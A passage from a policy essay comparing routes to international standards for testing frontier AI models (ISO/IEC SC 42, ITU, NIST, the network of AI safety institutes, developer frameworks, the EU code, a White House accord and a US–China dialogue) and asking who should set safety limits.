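SC 42's testing documents are narrower. One concerns the robustness of neural networks, and another measures how well an AI system sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. Testers can compare a classifier's answers with the correct ones. A frontier model may write a program or carry out a long series of actions, and these tasks often have no single correct answer. F.748.44 covers more of what such a model does, but it also includes little about the dangers. SC 42's planned guidance on generative AI addresses weapons and malware, but it treats them as risks for an organisation to manage and provides no common test.

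The next proposal for SC 42 may come from the United States. In May 2026 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a group to prepare a "zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI systems, a preliminary but fairly complete text that NIST hands over to a private-sector standards process. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security, which will share ways of measuring AI models' capabilities in those fields.

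If the zero draft reached SC 42, other countries could vote it down or demand changes, but NIST and the companies that helped it would already have chosen the structure and most of the definitions. Outsiders may also struggle to find out who influenced the text. A consortium does this work, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of its meetings or accomplishments. The consortium also aims to promote American AI technology, which may make other countries more suspicious of its drafts.

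### The safety institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a separate, ten-member group for the science of testing. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair and more than $11 million in research funding, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members.

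In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as a refocusing of the network's priorities. The US government had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still evaluates frontier models (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026).

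The institutes have run joint tests, mainly to compare their methods and find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice, which is for outside organisations that test models. It covers:

- defining the aim of an evaluation and choosing suitable benchmarks
- using comparable settings and scoring rules
- improving "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can
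- keeping logs and finding errors in the test itself

An evaluator who followed this guidance would be less likely to judge a model safe on the basis of a badly run test. The guidance meets the needs of frontier testing better than F.748.44 does, but it is not a formal international standard, and it leaves others to decide which results are acceptable. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

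### Limits that developers set for themselves

Developers mostly decide for themselves which test results are too dangerous. Several publish frameworks that name worrying capabilities, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards they would add if a model had those capabilities. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, so two companies could get the same score on the same test and respond differently.

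The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts this approach under public supervision. A company can sign the code to show how it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to state in advance what level of risk they would accept, test their models against it and report to the Commission's AI Office. Even in Europe, the developer proposes the limit, though the Commission can challenge it and impose fines.

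Developers can rely on the code until there is a harmonised standard for these models. If the Commission requested one, the national bodies of EEA countries would decide whether to adopt it. The Commission doesn't seem to be looking for a global replacement. In October 2026 its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

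A few days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for much more. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also said developers should at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks. Unlike a common method for scoring tests, this requirement would place a real burden on developers, and it would need the support of their home governments.

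### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026): internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

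The auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This presumably means as the company intends, since the accord sets no common limits, so a company with loose limits could pass its audit as easily as one with strict limits.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Writing in Fortune, Desai (*Schellman CEO*, 2026) sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the worry is reasonable when each company can choose its own assessor.

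The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. This lets six American companies write safety standards without giving a vote to any foreign government, or even to ANSI. They could work faster than SC 42 and would know much more about the models, but they would also be writing rules for themselves.

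### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, but the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council called it an "AI" dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

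Talks between the US and China could lead to a shared approach to testing. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not cover how developers should test their models.

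Incident reporting may be the easiest subject for a first common rule. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the American and Chinese governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. The United States may have taken the first step in October, when Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

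A threshold for reporting incidents is easier to accept than one for releasing models, because it doesn't require either country to hold back a product. The US government has also ruled out agreeing to much more with other countries. On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

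### What other states could block

| Route | Who decides | Could other states block it? |
|---|---|---|
| ITU Recommendation | ITU member states, with companies doing much of the drafting | Yes, even one state under the traditional process |
| SC 42 International Standard | National bodies | Yes, with 13 no votes if all 48 P-members vote and nobody else does |
| NIST zero draft | NIST and its consortium | Only after someone submits it to an international body |
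| Institutes' guidance | The network's ten members | No |
| Developers' frameworks | Each developer | No |
| EU code of practice | EU authorities and the companies that sign | No |
| White House accord | Six American companies and the White House | No |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | No |

Nearly all the existing limits and duties are in the last four rows. Other states can refuse to recognise them but can't vote against them. A coalition could block a text only if the sponsors wanted the wider recognition of an international standard and brought the text to the ITU or SC 42.

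A coalition that blocked a test in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, could even reduce its own influence. If the subcommittee rejected a method for testing dangerous capabilities, AI safety institutes and developers would go on using their own methods, and the coalition would have lost a text it could have amended.

### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy paper, compared three groups that could write frontier safety standards, rating each for responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise. The first was a small group of rich countries, the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration (a 2024 statement on AI by ten countries and the EU). The second either added China to that group or consisted of just the United States and China. The third was the whole of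 SC 42.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Guidance on test methods |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
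| All of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside | Mostly definitions, process standards and guidance |

The institutes' network most closely resembles the first group, though Kenya joined and Germany and Italy were not among its first members. The paper predicted that like-minded countries would work quickly and could agree on safety thresholds. The network took about 20 months to finish its first guidance on testing, within the usual range for an international standard, and has not published common thresholds. Similar political systems don't remove the conflict between a country that hosts developers and one that only uses their models. The American government's move away from the word "safety" probably also made thresholds harder to discuss.

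The paper was more accurate about the second group. It said the United States and China were best suited to standards that build trust, such as those for incident response, and identified American suspicion of China as the main obstacle. But it expected the safety institutes and their Chinese counterparts to negotiate, and hoped for political backing before a Paris summit in early 2025. The agreement came more than a year later, and the Treasury secretary was its main public spokesperson. The channel would let one government warn the other, but it is not yet a standard for what a developer does after an incident.

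SC 42 has become more inclusive since the paper counted 39 participating members, and it has mostly written general documents, as the paper predicted. The paper suggested that safety institutes could advise their countries' national standards bodies, which often depend on industry for expertise. That suggestion still looks sensible, because any country with an institute could follow it without changing ISO's rules.

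The paper paid less attention to the ITU, partly because critics thought its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals. Yet the ITU approved a benchmark standard in less than half the time the network took to produce its guidance. This suggests that a large membership is not the main cause of delay, since the ITU has nearly 200 member states and can still move quickly when few of them object. A standard with a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, however, would probably have taken much longer.

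### Whether outsiders' votes count

The first argument for ignoring outsiders is that an evaluator needs permission from the developer, and perhaps from the developer's government, to test a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute early access in 2024 under non-binding agreements (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

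Britain's access to new American models has proved fragile. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had judged them secure. Washington reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan expected access to the latest models to continue but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

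AISI is the best-funded government agency of its kind, and Britain is a close American ally. A country with neither advantage could help pass a good testing standard in SC 42 and still be unable to test unreleased American models. Most of the computing power for training frontier models is in the United States and China, so a coalition of other countries could not easily build its own to test instead.

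Outsiders can still test a released model as ordinary customers, although its safeguards may hide what it could do without them. Anyone can download and test an open model without asking the developer. Chinese officials used the 2026 Geneva summit to promote open models to poorer countries, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). A ministry that adopts a Chinese open model might also find it convenient to use a test from the CAICT-led system.

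Governments can also require test results before they buy a system, license it for use in hospitals or let a data centre run it. Philippe Metzger, head of the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that standards give companies credibility, market access and easier financing. Developers that want customers in many countries therefore have some reason to accept tests they didn't write.

Some governments might use a system based on F.748.44 while others use the institutes' methods. This would be only a nuisance for developers if governments just wanted to see the scores. It would be more serious if each group set its own pass mark, because a model could then pass in one group of countries and fail in another.

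Outsiders' votes probably count for more in deciding how to test products on the market than in deciding how to test models before release. Outsiders depend on developers and host governments to run pre-release tests and share the results.

### Who should set the limits

Critics often object that standards set by small groups lack legitimacy. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, makes a version of this objection in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She contrasts a G7 meeting of heads of state and technology executives with the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 researchers come from many regions. If a dangerous model caused a disaster, people in countries outside the group would also suffer, despite having had no say in how much risk was acceptable. A closed group's standard would also have less legal force, since after *US–Tuna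 II* trade law would not require other governments to use it.

Defenders of small groups can reply that some tests are unsafe to share widely. The Canadian safety institute argues for openness about the aims and methods of evaluations, but would withhold sensitive data on subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. Sharing test questions with a committee of 50 countries would be risky if the questions might help someone make a weapon. The 2024 paper also suggests that the institutes could write a standard and then submit it to SC 42, where a wider group would vote on it if the sponsors were willing to accept changes.

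Large bodies are not always representative either. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and ZTE. Researchers and campaigners complained in an open letter that the commission included no one from civil society or academia. A government's vote in the ITU may likewise be weak evidence of what its citizens want.

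The reply works well for test methods, where specialists can check each other's results and only a few people need to see the most dangerous material. It is much weaker for safety limits. In the earlier example, the host would accept ten times as much risk as the buyer, and knowing more about the test would not settle whose limit should apply.

Finlay proposes linking the institutes' network to the UN panel, so that a broader group could help decide what to measure. This would leave the technical work with the institutes, and it seems easier to arrange than a new organisation. But the United States belongs to the network and voted against appointing the panel's members, so it might resist the link.

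Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to use the country's G20 presidency to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so a text from it would have broader support than one from the institutes. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text that went beyond sharing test methods.
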